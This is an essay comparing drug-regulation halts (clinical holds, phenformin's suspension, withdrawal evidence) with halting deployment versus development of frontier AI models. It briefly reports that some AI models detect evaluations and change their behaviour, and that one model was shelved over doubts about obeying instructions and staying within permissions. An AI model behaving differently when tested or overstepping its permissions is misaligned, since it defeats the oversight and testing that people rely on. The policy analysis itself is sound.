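# Halting deployment versus halting development of dangerous AI: lessons from drug holds and recalls

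## What is the difference between halting deployment and halting development?

A regulator or company that finds a product dangerous can halt its deployment, its development, or both. A *deployment halt* keeps the product from outside users, though work on it may continue. A *development halt* stops some or all of the work of making and testing it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, has both powers. It can refuse to let a company sell a drug, and it can refuse to let the company test the drug on people.

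The same choice now comes up for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks. It could keep the model from customers but continue to train it, test it and let its own engineers use it, or it could stop the training as well. Keeping the model from customers prevents them from misusing it, but doesn't address any danger that begins before release.

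### From laboratory to pharmacy, from training to release

Researchers first test a drug in the laboratory and in animals to answer basic questions about safety, according to the FDA's *The Drug Development Process*. Before testing it in people, the company responsible for the trial must send the agency its animal results, manufacturing details and study plans. The FDA's *Step 3* says reviewers then have 30 days to let the trial begin or to impose a clinical hold, an order not to start or continue the trial.

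Human trials come in three phases. In Phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, for several months to learn how much of it the body tolerates. Phase 2 lasts up to two years and gathers more safety data from as many as several hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 lasts one to four years and involves 300 to 3,000 patients, which lets researchers find out whether the drug works and gives them a better chance of seeing rare side effects. By the FDA's figures, about 70 per cent of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33 per cent from Phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent from Phase 3, so only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three.

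FDA reviewers then examine all the data and approve or refuse the drug. By default, they used to require two large controlled trials. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), two of the agency's top officials, announced in February 2026 that one trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, Al-Faruque (2026) reports that former officials were uneasy about how the agency had arrived at the change. Once a drug is on sale, the FDA keeps monitoring it for harm.

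A frontier model starts with pretraining. The company runs huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its *weights*, until it predicts that data well. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) put the cost of training the most capable models of the time at over 100 million dollars and noted that the result amounts to a single computer file. Anyone with a copy can run the model. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earns reward. This is one form of "post-training", the refinement after pretraining. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment, reported that improvements in ability increasingly come from post-training.

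During evaluation, staff and sometimes outside testers probe the model for dangerous abilities and check whether its safeguards hold. Internal use overlaps with evaluation, as employees and automated agents working for them use the model inside the company for tasks such as writing code. A limited release then gives the model to selected partners. In spring 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a select group of technology companies because the model could find and potentially exploit software vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *White House Weighs Safety Reviews for Frontier AI Models*. General release makes a model available to everyone, usually over the internet and sometimes as a downloadable file. Developers try to spread their safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does limited damage, according to the *International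 AI Safety Report* (2025).

Both sequences release a product to more people in steps, but the permissions they require are very different. A drug sponsor has to satisfy the FDA before the first volunteer takes the drug and again before the first sale, while an American AI company needs no general federal licence for the equivalent testing or for sales. Internal use of AI also has no real counterpart in medicine, since a pharmaceutical company does not run its own business on an unapproved compound.

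### Four combinations

Since a halt can fall on either activity, there are four possibilities.

| What stops | Drug example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A drug is on sale while its maker runs trials for new uses | A model is on general release while its maker trains the successor |
| Deployment only | A company pulls a drug from pharmacies but keeps studying it in a narrower group of patients | Anthropic took Claude Fable off the market in mid-2026 and later brought it back with new limits |
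| Development only | The FDA holds a trial of a drug in a new disease; pharmacies go on selling it for the old one | A company pauses a training run and goes on selling its existing model |
| Both | A maker ends a drug's sale and all its trials | A company withdraws a model and stops all further training of it |

Halting development while leaving the existing product on sale makes sense when the risk lies in the new work, such as testing a higher dose, treating sicker patients, or building a more capable model.

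Halting deployment alone is the more natural compromise because it protects the public and leaves the company free to find and fix the problem. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, noted that Claude Fable returned with new guardrails that limited its capabilities. Anthropic could hardly have added those if all work on the model had stopped. A company can also hold a product back before releasing it. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026) that OpenAI shelved its newest model in autumn 2026 after tests raised doubts about whether it obeyed instructions and stayed within its permissions.

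### The idea of an FDA for AI

The drug comparison entered AI policy through licensing proposals, which from the start raised the question of whether to regulate deployment alone or development too. At a congressional hearing in 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, asked for an FDA-like regime that would evaluate "large-scale deployment" of AI. A paper by Anderljung and colleagues from the same year, excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, suggested a licence to deploy a frontier model widely "and potentially to develop it as well".

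In 2024, Salvador proposed a detailed scheme that required approval both before training and before release, modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, with the FDA as a second example. A developer planning a training run above some large amount of computation would need authorisation to start, and would have to supply a timeline, an estimate of how the model's capabilities would grow, and proof of its security measures. During the monitored training, the regulator and developer would draw up a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The model could go on the market only if it met every requirement. Salvador wanted approval before training largely because of theft, since a foreign state that copies the weights of a model not yet in use has, in effect, trained that model itself. Salvador also expected some developers to evade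 the scheme by using unapproved models internally.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether this kind of regime could work. They argued that it is effective in medicine because it combines mandatory tests with a veto. The regulator sets a higher bar for launching a product than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. The firm also has reason to stay on good terms with the agency, because its future profits depend on drugs still awaiting approval. In *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the AI Now Institute argued that without a gate to the market, rich technology firms can treat fines as a routine expense. A memo from the same project added that the FDA's ability to act drops markedly once a drug is on sale, which is a reason to stop products early. In July 2024, however, the institute thought that pre-market enforcement of any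 kind for AI looked like "a distant prospect".

In May 2026, after the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which models would reach the public once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The draft that followed was much weaker. Developers would voluntarily give the government access to models for 90 days before launch, and the National Security Agency would test them. The agency's evaluations are classified, whereas the FDA publishes its own (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). President Donald Trump withdrew even this version hours before the signing, saying it "could have been a blocker".

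The order Trump did sign on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cut the window to at most 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubted that this left enough time for government testers and a developer to settle a disagreement about how serious a flaw was, let alone to fix it. Under another clause, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, so on paper the order created no gate on either development or deployment.

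Within weeks, however, the government used export controls to force Claude Fable off the market. The Cato Institute called the outcome "a licensing system in disguise". It opposes any FDA-style approval because it thinks such systems invite political favouritism and capture by industry, but it considered the improvised version worse because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds through an established process. In October, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval of AI (Shibu, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). According to 凤凰网, Hinton said that drug companies spend around a billion dollars to convince the FDA before they can sell a drug, and that AI companies should face at least that cost. His proposal would require approval before release, but one of the dangers he described, people using AI to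 improve AI, could arise before a model is released.

### Where the comparison strains

Some critics object to the FDA itself. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), a reply to Hassett, uses the example of propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. A needless halt also harms people, though they are harder to identify than those harmed by a bad drug. This is an argument against any halt, and perhaps a stronger one against halting development, which delays every later use as well as the first.

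One objection specific to AI is that a model costs almost nothing to copy. A drug that fails in development sits on a shelf, and Carpenter and Ezell see little risk of anyone seizing it for another use. With a model, they find little besides intellectual property law and good computer security to stop someone from stealing the weights or building something similar. They therefore ask whether some development work, such as a large training run or the operation of the data centre that houses the model, should also need a regulator's approval.

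Models also change constantly. The FDA can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. An AI company or a customer can alter a model's behaviour with a little extra training, or give it new tools through software, and each change may alter the risk. It is unclear when an altered model becomes a new product that needs a new approval, or how far the old test results still apply.

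A general-purpose model also has no fixed use. A drug treats a known disease in a known population, and toxicologists have spent decades learning how to measure harms such as liver damage. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for a system that will write software for one customer and give medical advice to the next. Carpenter and Ezell count this among the greatest obstacles because regulators may be unable to estimate the probability of the harms, or even to imagine all of them. For similar reasons, the AI Now Institute thought FDA methods would suit particular applications better than the general models underneath. Testing is also less reliable for AI because some models, unlike drugs, can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour to match, according to a press release that AAP carried as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging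 Risks*.

Carpenter and Ezell still do not think approval is impossible. Large training runs need so much computing power that outsiders may be able to detect them, and the FDA itself took decades to gain the power to block drugs before sale. The US food and drug law of 1906 allowed the government to act only after a product was on sale. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* recounts how, ten years later, the law's enforcers tested Clark Stanley's snake oil, found that it was mostly mineral oil and fined him 20 dollars. Proof of safety before sale became compulsory in 1938, after a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. Its maker had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. Proof that a drug works became compulsory in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell caution that learning from disasters in this way is risky with AI, because the worst failures might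 be irreversible.

### The assumption behind a gate at release

Marcus, Hassett and Hinton all placed the safety check just before public release. That is nearly the right point for drugs, because a drug can't poison people who don't take it. The main exception is trial volunteers, who take it before release, which is why the FDA can stop trials as well as sales. But a company may already be using an AI model internally before releasing it, and a thief can copy it. Halting deployment alone is adequate only if a model does little harm before it reaches users, despite these risks.

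## How do drug regulators stop a trial, and how do they stop a sale?

The FDA can stop a trial with a phone call. Taking an approved drug off the market against its maker's wishes normally involves a formal hearing. The only faster route, for emergencies, requires a decision by a cabinet secretary, who cannot delegate it.

### The clinical hold

Under federal drug regulations (eCFR), a company's investigational new drug application (IND) takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The FDA therefore has to approve a drug's first sale but not its first trial, which can begin if the agency does nothing. The agency's review during those 30 days is meant to protect participants from unreasonable risk, according to the National Institutes of Health guide *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024).

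Some in the industry think this short deadline causes holds. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA associate commissioner, complained in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline While Those For Drugs Hit* (2023) that the agency may start asking questions on the 29th day, and that after several rounds "some trials never go off clinical hold". Peter Marks, who then ran the FDA's biologics centre, attributed the many holds on cell and gene therapies to a growing number of trials, inexperienced companies and applications missing important pieces. He conceded that his staff's workload was also a factor.

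The FDA can hold a Phase 1 trial on any of five grounds:

- Volunteers face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The investigators lack the training or experience to run the trial.
- The brochure that describes the drug to investigators is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application has too little information for the FDA to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease, and the trial shuts out men or women who have it because the drug might harm their fertility or future children.

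The fourth ground lets the agency stop a trial without any evidence that the drug is dangerous. The company has to supply the missing information before anyone takes a dose.

All five grounds also apply in Phases 2 and 3, where the FDA can hold a trial for a further reason, that its plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". A badly designed trial would put hundreds of patients at risk and teach researchers little. The FDA has more grounds for stopping studies without proper controls, such as when a study draws patients away from a better trial or uses up a scarce drug. In those two cases it ordinarily blocks only new enrolment and lets existing patients continue.

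Many holds concern mundane problems. Examples in FDA's *IND Application Procedures* include a drug with an impurity that might be harmful, animal studies too limited to support the planned dose or length of treatment, and a plan to dose every volunteer at once, instead of staggering the doses, with a product that could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. Under FDA's *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2004), the agency may also hold a study whose investigator has seriously broken the rules or submitted false information, along with other studies the same person works on, because other penalties may come too late to protect the participants.

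Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to settle the matter with the sponsor before ordering a hold. If that fails, the director of the review division responsible for the drug can issue the order, by telephone if necessary, and has up to 30 days to explain it in writing. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* records that a number of commenters objected to both the grounds for holds and the process when the agency wrote these procedures into its regulations in 1987. Companies seldom go to court over a hold, but in November 2019 the gene therapy company Regenxbio sued, accusing the FDA of holding its eye treatment without warning or a reasoned explanation. The agency lifted the hold two months later.

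If a trial has not begun, a hold means nobody may receive the drug. If the trial is under way, investigators must stop recruiting and should take existing patients off the drug. The FDA can make an exception where stopping treatment would be less safe than continuing it.

A full hold stops every trial under an IND, while a partial hold stops only some of them, or part of one. The FDA used both on TKM-Ebola, an experimental Ebola drug. *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* (Singh, 2015) recounts that the agency held the drug's Phase 1 trial in July 2014 because healthy volunteers had raised levels of cytokines, proteins that drive inflammation. An Ebola epidemic was spreading in West Africa at the time, and in August the FDA eased the order to a partial hold, which opened the way to giving the drug to infected patients. The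 risk could be worth taking for someone likely to die of Ebola, even though it was unacceptable for a healthy volunteer.

A hold can also cover drugs other than the one that prompted it. In January 2026 the FDA put trials of two Regenxbio gene therapies on hold after doctors found a brain tumour in a patient treated with one of them about four years earlier. According to BioInsights' *Industry Insights* (2026), the agency thought the two therapies might share the risk, although no other treated patient had developed a tumour.

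### Lifting a hold or ending the trial

To restart the trial, the sponsor has to answer every problem in the hold letter. The FDA then has 30 days to reply in writing, but the trial can't resume just because the agency misses that deadline. Before a hold, by contrast, a trial can go ahead if the FDA doesn't respond. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* shows that the agency answered on time 263 of the 288 sponsors' responses it received in fiscal year 2024. A sponsor that disagrees with the hold can ask the agency to reconsider.

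If every trial under an IND remains on hold for a year, the FDA may make the IND inactive, and after five inactive years the agency may propose to terminate it. If the IND is terminated, the sponsor must end all trials under it and recall or otherwise dispose of unused supplies of the drug. eCFR's *§ 312.44 Termination* lists other grounds for termination, including false statements to the agency, commercial promotion of the unapproved drug, failure to report serious side effects and, in the later phases, convincing evidence that the drug doesn't work.

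Terminating an IND normally takes much longer than imposing a hold. The FDA proposes termination, gives the sponsor 30 days to respond, and must offer a hearing if it rejects the response. But if it finds "an immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals", the head of the drug or biologics centre terminates the IND at once, and any hearing comes afterwards.

### How many holds, and how long they last

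The FDA's drug centre imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, 259 full and 121 partial, according to Pink Sheet, a trade publication that obtained some of its data through a freedom of information request. The total was the highest in 12 years and almost double the 198 in 2012. The biologics centre imposed another 115 holds in calendar year 2022. Of these, 70 were on cell and gene therapies, down from 147 in 2018. At a 2024 conference, an official from the biologics centre attributed the fall to early talks with companies (RAPS's *Convergence*, 2024).

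A Wall Street Journal review found many more, an average of 664 halted trials a year from 2017 to 2021, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023). The Journal and Pink Sheet must have counted different things, because even Pink Sheet's highest yearly totals for drugs, cell and gene therapies, and other biologics add up to only 622. One IND can cover several trials, which may explain some of the gap.

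In the part of 2023 that Pink Sheet covered, the biologics centre imposed 65 holds, 40 of them on cell and gene therapies. The FDA's performance report runs to 2025, but it counts sponsors' replies to holds, not the holds themselves. The agency received between 261 and 344 replies a year from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, and 239 in 2025. These figures are at best a rough guide to the number of holds, since some companies never reply and others reply more than once.

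By any of these counts, holds affect a small share of drug research. In 2025 the drug centre received 1,960 new INDs (FDA, *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*), and 15,124 INDs had some activity (FDA, *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity*). The 380 holds in 2022 equal about one for every 40 INDs active in 2025. New applications are more likely to be held. In fiscal year 2013 the centre held 125 of 1,410, or about 9 per cent, within the first 30 days.

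Most holds are temporary. Clinical Leader (2024) cites a study of 33 holds from 2020 to 2022 in which the FDA had formally lifted about 80 per cent, after an average of 6.2 months, though some lasted more than 19 months. The study covered only cell and gene therapies whose holds had become public, so the average may not apply to ordinary pills. The average also leaves out holds still in force. The FDA lifted a hold on Sarepta's gene therapy for muscular dystrophy after two months, but took a year to lift a partial hold on bluebird bio's treatment for sickle cell disease. NIH says delays this long are especially hard on small companies.

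A hold also does not apply in other countries. In December 2025, the FDA stopped Denali from starting a Phase 1 trial in Pompe disease, but the company still planned to apply within months to run a trial in Europe, according to Fierce Biotech's *IND* page.

### Stopping a drug already on sale

Once a drug is on sale, the mildest step regulators can take is to change its label by adding a warning or narrowing the recommended uses. This relies on doctors to read the label and change what they prescribe.

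The FDA can also restrict who supplies a drug, and how. The Fifth Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, noted that for certain drugs for serious illnesses, the agency may limit supply to particular facilities or specially trained doctors, or require specified medical procedures alongside the drug. These conditions are now usually part of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy, or REMS. According to State of Washington's *Complaint* (2023), there were only 60 REMS among more than 20,000 approved prescription products. The states suing wanted the FDA to drop its restrictions on the abortion drug mifepristone, so they had reason to stress how rare a REMS is. Such restrictions are a partial deployment halt, since they cut off some patients and leave the drug available to others.

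In a recall, the company removes or corrects products it has already supplied. For most drugs, the FDA can request a recall but not order one. It sorts recalls into three classes by how dangerous the product is. Class I means there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Class II means the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the chance of serious harm is remote. Class III means harm is unlikely. The classes describe the defective product, which may be a single contaminated batch of a drug the FDA still considers safe, so even a Class I recall can leave the drug's approval in place.

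The FDA can end sales altogether by withdrawing a drug's approval. It has to notify the maker and offer a hearing first, and the drug can stay on the market while the case proceeds. But if the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds "an imminent hazard to the public health", the secretary may suspend approval immediately and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary cannot delegate this power, and no secretary used it until 1977.

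### Phenformin

Phenformin was a pill for adults with diabetes who did not depend on insulin. It controlled their blood sugar with fewer restrictions on diet and delayed their need for injections. It could also cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of lactic acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. The history of the case comes from *Memorandum and Order*, the opinion of Corcoran, the federal judge who heard the challenge to the suspension.

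| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1976 | An FDA advisory committee unanimously recommends taking phenformin off the market |
| January 1977 | Manufacturers change the label |
| 22 April | The Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitions the secretary to suspend the drug |
| 6 May | The FDA begins ordinary withdrawal proceedings, with hearings due to start in October |
| 13 May | The FDA holds a public hearing on the petition |
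| 25 July | The secretary, Joseph Califano, suspends approval and gives companies 90 days to end general sales |
| 29 August | Seven doctors and six patients sue |
| 23 October | The deadline for ending general sales |
| 25 October | The court refuses to block the order |

The FDA's Bureau of Drugs estimated that between 0.25 and 4 of every 1,000 users developed lactic acidosis each year. Half of the cases were fatal, so the estimated death rate was between 0.125 and 2 per 1,000 users, or 5 to 80 times the rate for other widely used drugs known to kill some patients even when used properly. The bureau expected between 4 and 60 deaths each month, which implies that somewhat fewer than 400,000 Americans were taking the drug.

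These figures were very rough, and the highest was about 16 times the lowest. But Califano had other evidence. Norway and Canada had ended sales after their own cases of lactic acidosis, four more countries had reported cases, and several diabetes clinics in major American hospitals had stopped using the drug.

Califano compared the harm expected during ordinary withdrawal proceedings with the harm of acting sooner. The relevant factors were how serious and how likely the harm was, whether patients could move safely to other treatments, whether the ordinary process would probably end in withdrawal anyway, and whether a milder measure would be enough. Officials thought the ordinary process could take another 6 to 12 months, during which 10 to 700 people could die. Manufacturers argued that the new label would reduce deaths, but Califano did not expect it to cut use quickly enough.

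The doctors and patients who sued argued that an imminent hazard had to be a crisis, and that this could not be one because much of the data was old. They also said the law did not authorize Califano to delay the order for 90 days or to set up limited distribution for patients who still needed the drug.

Corcoran (1977), in *Forsham v. Califano*, rejected all of this. The judge held, by analogy with pesticide law, that a hazard is imminent if serious harm is substantially likely before ordinary proceedings can finish. Old data could support the finding because, by the FDA's account, the agency grasped the size of the risk only when it re-examined the data after the May hearing. Corcoran was most troubled by the harm to patients who would lose a drug they relied on, but thought the possible deaths outweighed it. The court took the bureau's estimates as given and asked only whether Califano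 had acted rationally on them, so the ruling did not settle how dangerous phenformin was.

Later evidence supported the same conclusion. Bergman, Boman and Wiholm (1978), in *Epidemiology of adverse drug reactions to phenformin and metformin*, analysed 72 suspected reactions to phenformin and its close relative, metformin, that had been reported in Sweden. Fifty-one were lactic acidosis, and all but one of those involved phenformin, as did every reported death.

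The suspension was slow for an emergency measure. Califano took 94 days to act on the petition and then allowed another 90 for sales to end, so general sales continued for six months after the petition and about a year after the advisers' recommendation. At the bureau's rates, between 12 and 180 people would have died during those 90 days if use had not fallen. But the delay gave patients time to change treatment, and the order still probably ended general sales several months sooner than a hearing would have.

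### Has anyone used the power since?

Phenformin appears to be the only drug a secretary has suspended in this way. In 1984 the Health Research Group tried again with phenylbutazone and oxyphenbutazone, two anti-inflammatory drugs that could cause fatal blood disorders. Using English data, it estimated 25.3 deaths per million users. The FDA adjusted the same data to fit the American population and arrived at 16, according to Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler*.

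The secretary at the time, Margaret Heckler, compared this with the figures behind the phenformin decision. Penicillin killed about 20 users per million through allergic reactions, and contraceptive pills killed 10 to 30 per million each year through blood clots. Heckler put the figure for phenformin at 60 to 1,000. The rates in Corcoran's opinion imply twice that, but this doesn't change the result of the comparison. Heckler therefore refused to suspend the two drugs and chose a new label that would make them a last resort.

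This set a demanding precedent, under which a drug could be more dangerous than its rivals and still not be an imminent hazard. Heckler compared only deaths from the two blood disorders, although the FDA had found that both drugs ranked relatively high among 12 similar anti-inflammatories for fatal reactions of all kinds. Norway had banned both drugs, and Heckler replied that other countries applied their own legal standards.

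The power still exists. The FDA acknowledged in litigation over mifepristone that the secretary could use it against any approved drug, according to Novielli's article *FDA admits in abortion pill lawsuit that HHS can suspend any drug*, published by the anti-abortion group Live Action.

Suspension is a much more ordinary measure in the European Union, where regulators must suspend, revoke or vary a drug's licence if they conclude that its risks outweigh its benefits, even without an emergency. For a drug licensed across the whole union, the European Medicines Agency's committees assess the evidence and the European Commission makes the binding decision. In the meantime, a member state can suspend use on its own territory if public health urgently requires it. A suspended licence can be restored once the company meets the regulators' conditions, so a European suspension is more like an American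 clinical hold than a withdrawal.

### What both kinds of halt leave alone

A clinical hold halts only the part of a drug's development in which people take the drug. Chemists can still make the compound, and toxicologists can still test it in rats. They often have to, because a company needs more laboratory work to get a hold lifted if the cause was an impurity or insufficient animal data.

Separate rules in the eCFR let a company ship an unapproved drug for laboratory or animal tests if it labels the drug as unfit for human use, takes care that the recipient really does such tests, and keeps records. The FDA can end these shipments if it finds the research unsafe or contrary to the public interest, so it has some power over earlier development. A clinical hold doesn't use that power, which restricts the supply of the drug to researchers but doesn't ban the research itself.

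Halts on sale also leave research alone. Califano's order ended the general marketing of phenformin, and a drug that loses its approval can still go into trials under an IND. Both powers therefore halt human exposure, one before approval and the other after it. They can be this narrow because a drug has to enter someone's body to cause harm, so a regulator who prevents that can safely let the rest of the work continue. Workplace and biosafety rules cover dangers within the laboratory, such as a toxic ingredient or an escaped virus, which a clinical hold does not address.

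## What triggers a drug halt, and how much evidence does it take?

Most drugs withdrawn for safety reasons were withdrawn because of case reports, in which doctors describe one or a few patients who fell ill after taking the drug. A case report has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patient would have fallen ill anyway. It also doesn't show how many other people took the drug without trouble. Regulators and companies have acted on such reports for decades, though often years after the first one appeared.

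### The evidence behind 462 withdrawals

The largest study of this evidence is *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, by the Oxford researchers Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016). They searched World Health Organization records, regulators' websites, reference books and medical databases for medicines that left the market in any country between 1950 and 2014, and found 644. They set aside 182, mostly herbal or over-the-counter products and drugs that companies had dropped for purely commercial reasons. For each of the remaining 462, they looked for the first published report of the side effect that led to its withdrawal. They graded the best evidence available before the year of withdrawal on a five-level scale, from systematic reviews of trials at the top to reasoning about a drug's mechanism at the bottom.

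Case reports were the best evidence for 330 of the 462 drugs, or about 71 per cent. A randomised trial or systematic review supported only 33 of the withdrawals. Another 56 rested on weaker evidence than case reports, mostly animal studies. The scale ranks case reports with case-control studies, which compare people who have an illness with similar people who don't, so some of the 330 may have had slightly better evidence than case reports.

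Reliance on case reports has declined. They were the best evidence for 85 per cent of the withdrawn drugs that came to market in the 1950s, 68 per cent of those from the 1980s, and 35 per cent of those from 2000 to 2008. The last figure is only 9 drugs out of 26.

*Investigation assessing the publicly available evidence supporting postmarketing withdrawals, revocations and suspensions* (Lane, Lynn and Shakir, 2018) examined 18 medicines that the European Union or one of its members withdrew or suspended between July 2012 and December 2016. Regulators cited case reports in 17 of the decisions and randomised trials in 13, and all but one decision drew on several kinds of evidence. These figures are not comparable with the Oxford ones, because Lane and colleagues counted every source that regulators cited, while the Oxford team counted only the best. In four earlier studies that Lane and colleagues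 reviewed, 4.5 to 36 per cent of regulatory actions rested on case reports alone.

When drugs were withdrawn because of deaths, the evidence was if anything weaker. An earlier paper by the Oxford team, *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs to which deaths have been attributed* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), examined 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because of deaths and found that 79 of the withdrawals (83 per cent) relied on case reports.

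### When a few cases are enough

A few case reports can be strong evidence if the illness is very rare without the drug. Suppose an infection normally strikes 1 in 100,000 patients like those who take a certain drug, and 3,000 people have taken it. If the drug doesn't affect the risk, the expected number of cases is 0.03 and the probability of two or more is less than 1 in 2,000, so two reports would be good reason to suspect the drug.

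Now suppose the illness is a heart attack, and 1 per cent of these patients would have one each year anyway, or about 30 in 3,000. If the drug caused three more, nobody could tell them from ordinary variation or identify the cause from a single patient's history. Finding that kind of harm takes a large controlled comparison. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks, was one of the few drugs in the study of deaths that were withdrawn because of evidence from randomised comparisons.

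Timing can also make a single case persuasive. Onakpoya and colleagues mention a patient who died within minutes of an injection of fanolesomab, a medical imaging agent. But most case reports are less clear, and researchers rarely check them. Of 63 suspected reactions that doctors described in five medical journals in 1997, 52 received no further detailed study, and controlled data supported the suspected link in only three. Most of the others were untested, so they were not necessarily false alarms.

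### Years between the first report and the halt

Among the 462 drugs, the median time from the first report of a side effect to the first withdrawal in any country was 6 years. For drugs that came to market after 1960, it was 3 years. Part of this drop comes from how the sample was chosen. A drug launched in 2005 could be included only if it had been withdrawn by 2014, so the newest drugs could not show long delays. Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent shortening of the delay among the post-1960 drugs. The time it took for a first report to appear, however, had clearly shortened.

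Deaths did not reliably speed up withdrawal. Of the 95 drugs linked to deaths, 81 came to market after 1950. Regulators or companies withdrew 31 of these within a year of the first reported death and 12 in the second year. The other 38, or 47 per cent, stayed on sale for more than two years, and the delay did not shorten over six decades. But both studies include only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. They leave out drugs that doctors wrongly suspected after a patient's death, so they can't show how many needless halts a quicker policy would have caused.

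Benfluorex shows how harmful a delay can be. Doctors in France prescribed it to obese patients with diabetes from 1976. Reports of damaged heart valves began to appear in 2003, but the drug stayed on the market until 2009. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016), an Oxford team's review of 25 obesity drugs, recounts this history and gives a toll of at least 1,300 deaths in France alone. Many of those who died must have taken the drug before 2003, so halting it at the first reports would not have saved them all.

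Halts take longest when the harm comes from misuse. In the study of deaths, drugs that killed people through overdose stayed on sale for an average of 13 years after the first reported death, compared with 4 years for drugs that killed at normal doses. Among the obesity drugs, the median delay was 7 years when the problem was abuse or dependence and 6 months when it was heart damage. Regulators may have thought that warnings and stricter prescribing could deal with misuse, or that users were partly at fault.

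Much of the delay seems to occur before any formal review. Regulators first have to notice a pattern, and by some estimates doctors and patients report fewer than 10 per cent of adverse reactions. In the European cases, regulators took a median of 204.5 days to decide once a review had begun. The quickest decisions took about three months, and the one on ketoconazole, an antifungal drug that can damage the liver, took 756 days.

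Companies also halt sales themselves, for reasons that may have little to do with any standard of evidence. *US postmarketed drug removals* (Bindel and Seifert, 2026) counts 166 drugs that left the American market between 1955 and 2026. The FDA withdrew 78 and manufacturers discontinued 88, with manufacturers making most of the decisions since the mid-1990s. A company may drop a drug because a better one has taken its customers, because side effects have made it less attractive, or both, and it often gives no exact reason. The maker of doxylamine, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy, stopped selling it after lawsuits over suspected birth defects.

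### How approval shifts the burden of proof

Before approval, the company has to show that its drug is safe enough, and the FDA can put a trial on hold for lack of information alone. After approval, a regulator that wants to end sales against the company's wishes has to build a case that can survive a hearing, so the drug stays on sale if the evidence is missing.

There are good reasons to move the burden of proof to the regulator once a drug is approved. The company has already shown that the drug works, and patients soon depend on it. But the burden moves before anyone has had much chance to detect rare or slow harms, because the trials that justify approval are often too small and short to reveal them. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MedShadow's *Many New Drugs Experience Postmarket Safety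 Issues*.

A team led by Joseph Ross of Yale followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, and found that 32 per cent, or about 71, had a significant safety problem after approval. Drug Discovery Trends' *One in three drugs found to pose safety risks post FDA approval* lists the agency's responses, which included 61 prominent "boxed" warnings on labels, 59 safety alerts and only three withdrawals. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that Canada withdrew a larger share, 22 of the 528 new drugs it approved between 1990 and 2009.

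Regulators usually try something milder before withdrawing a drug. Only about 5 to 7 per cent of drugs with a safety alert are later withdrawn, often after several earlier alerts, according to *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency*. This helps explain how a withdrawal can rest on weak evidence and still come late. Regulators may spend years on warnings and label changes while more reports arrive, even if nobody runs a proper study.

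Onakpoya and colleagues think that agencies have often applied the precautionary principle. Under this principle, a serious threat justifies action before science has fully established the cause, and the burden of showing that the product is safe would return to the company. Their view fits the quality of the evidence in their sample, but not the length of the delays or Margaret Heckler's refusal to suspend phenylbutazone in 1984.

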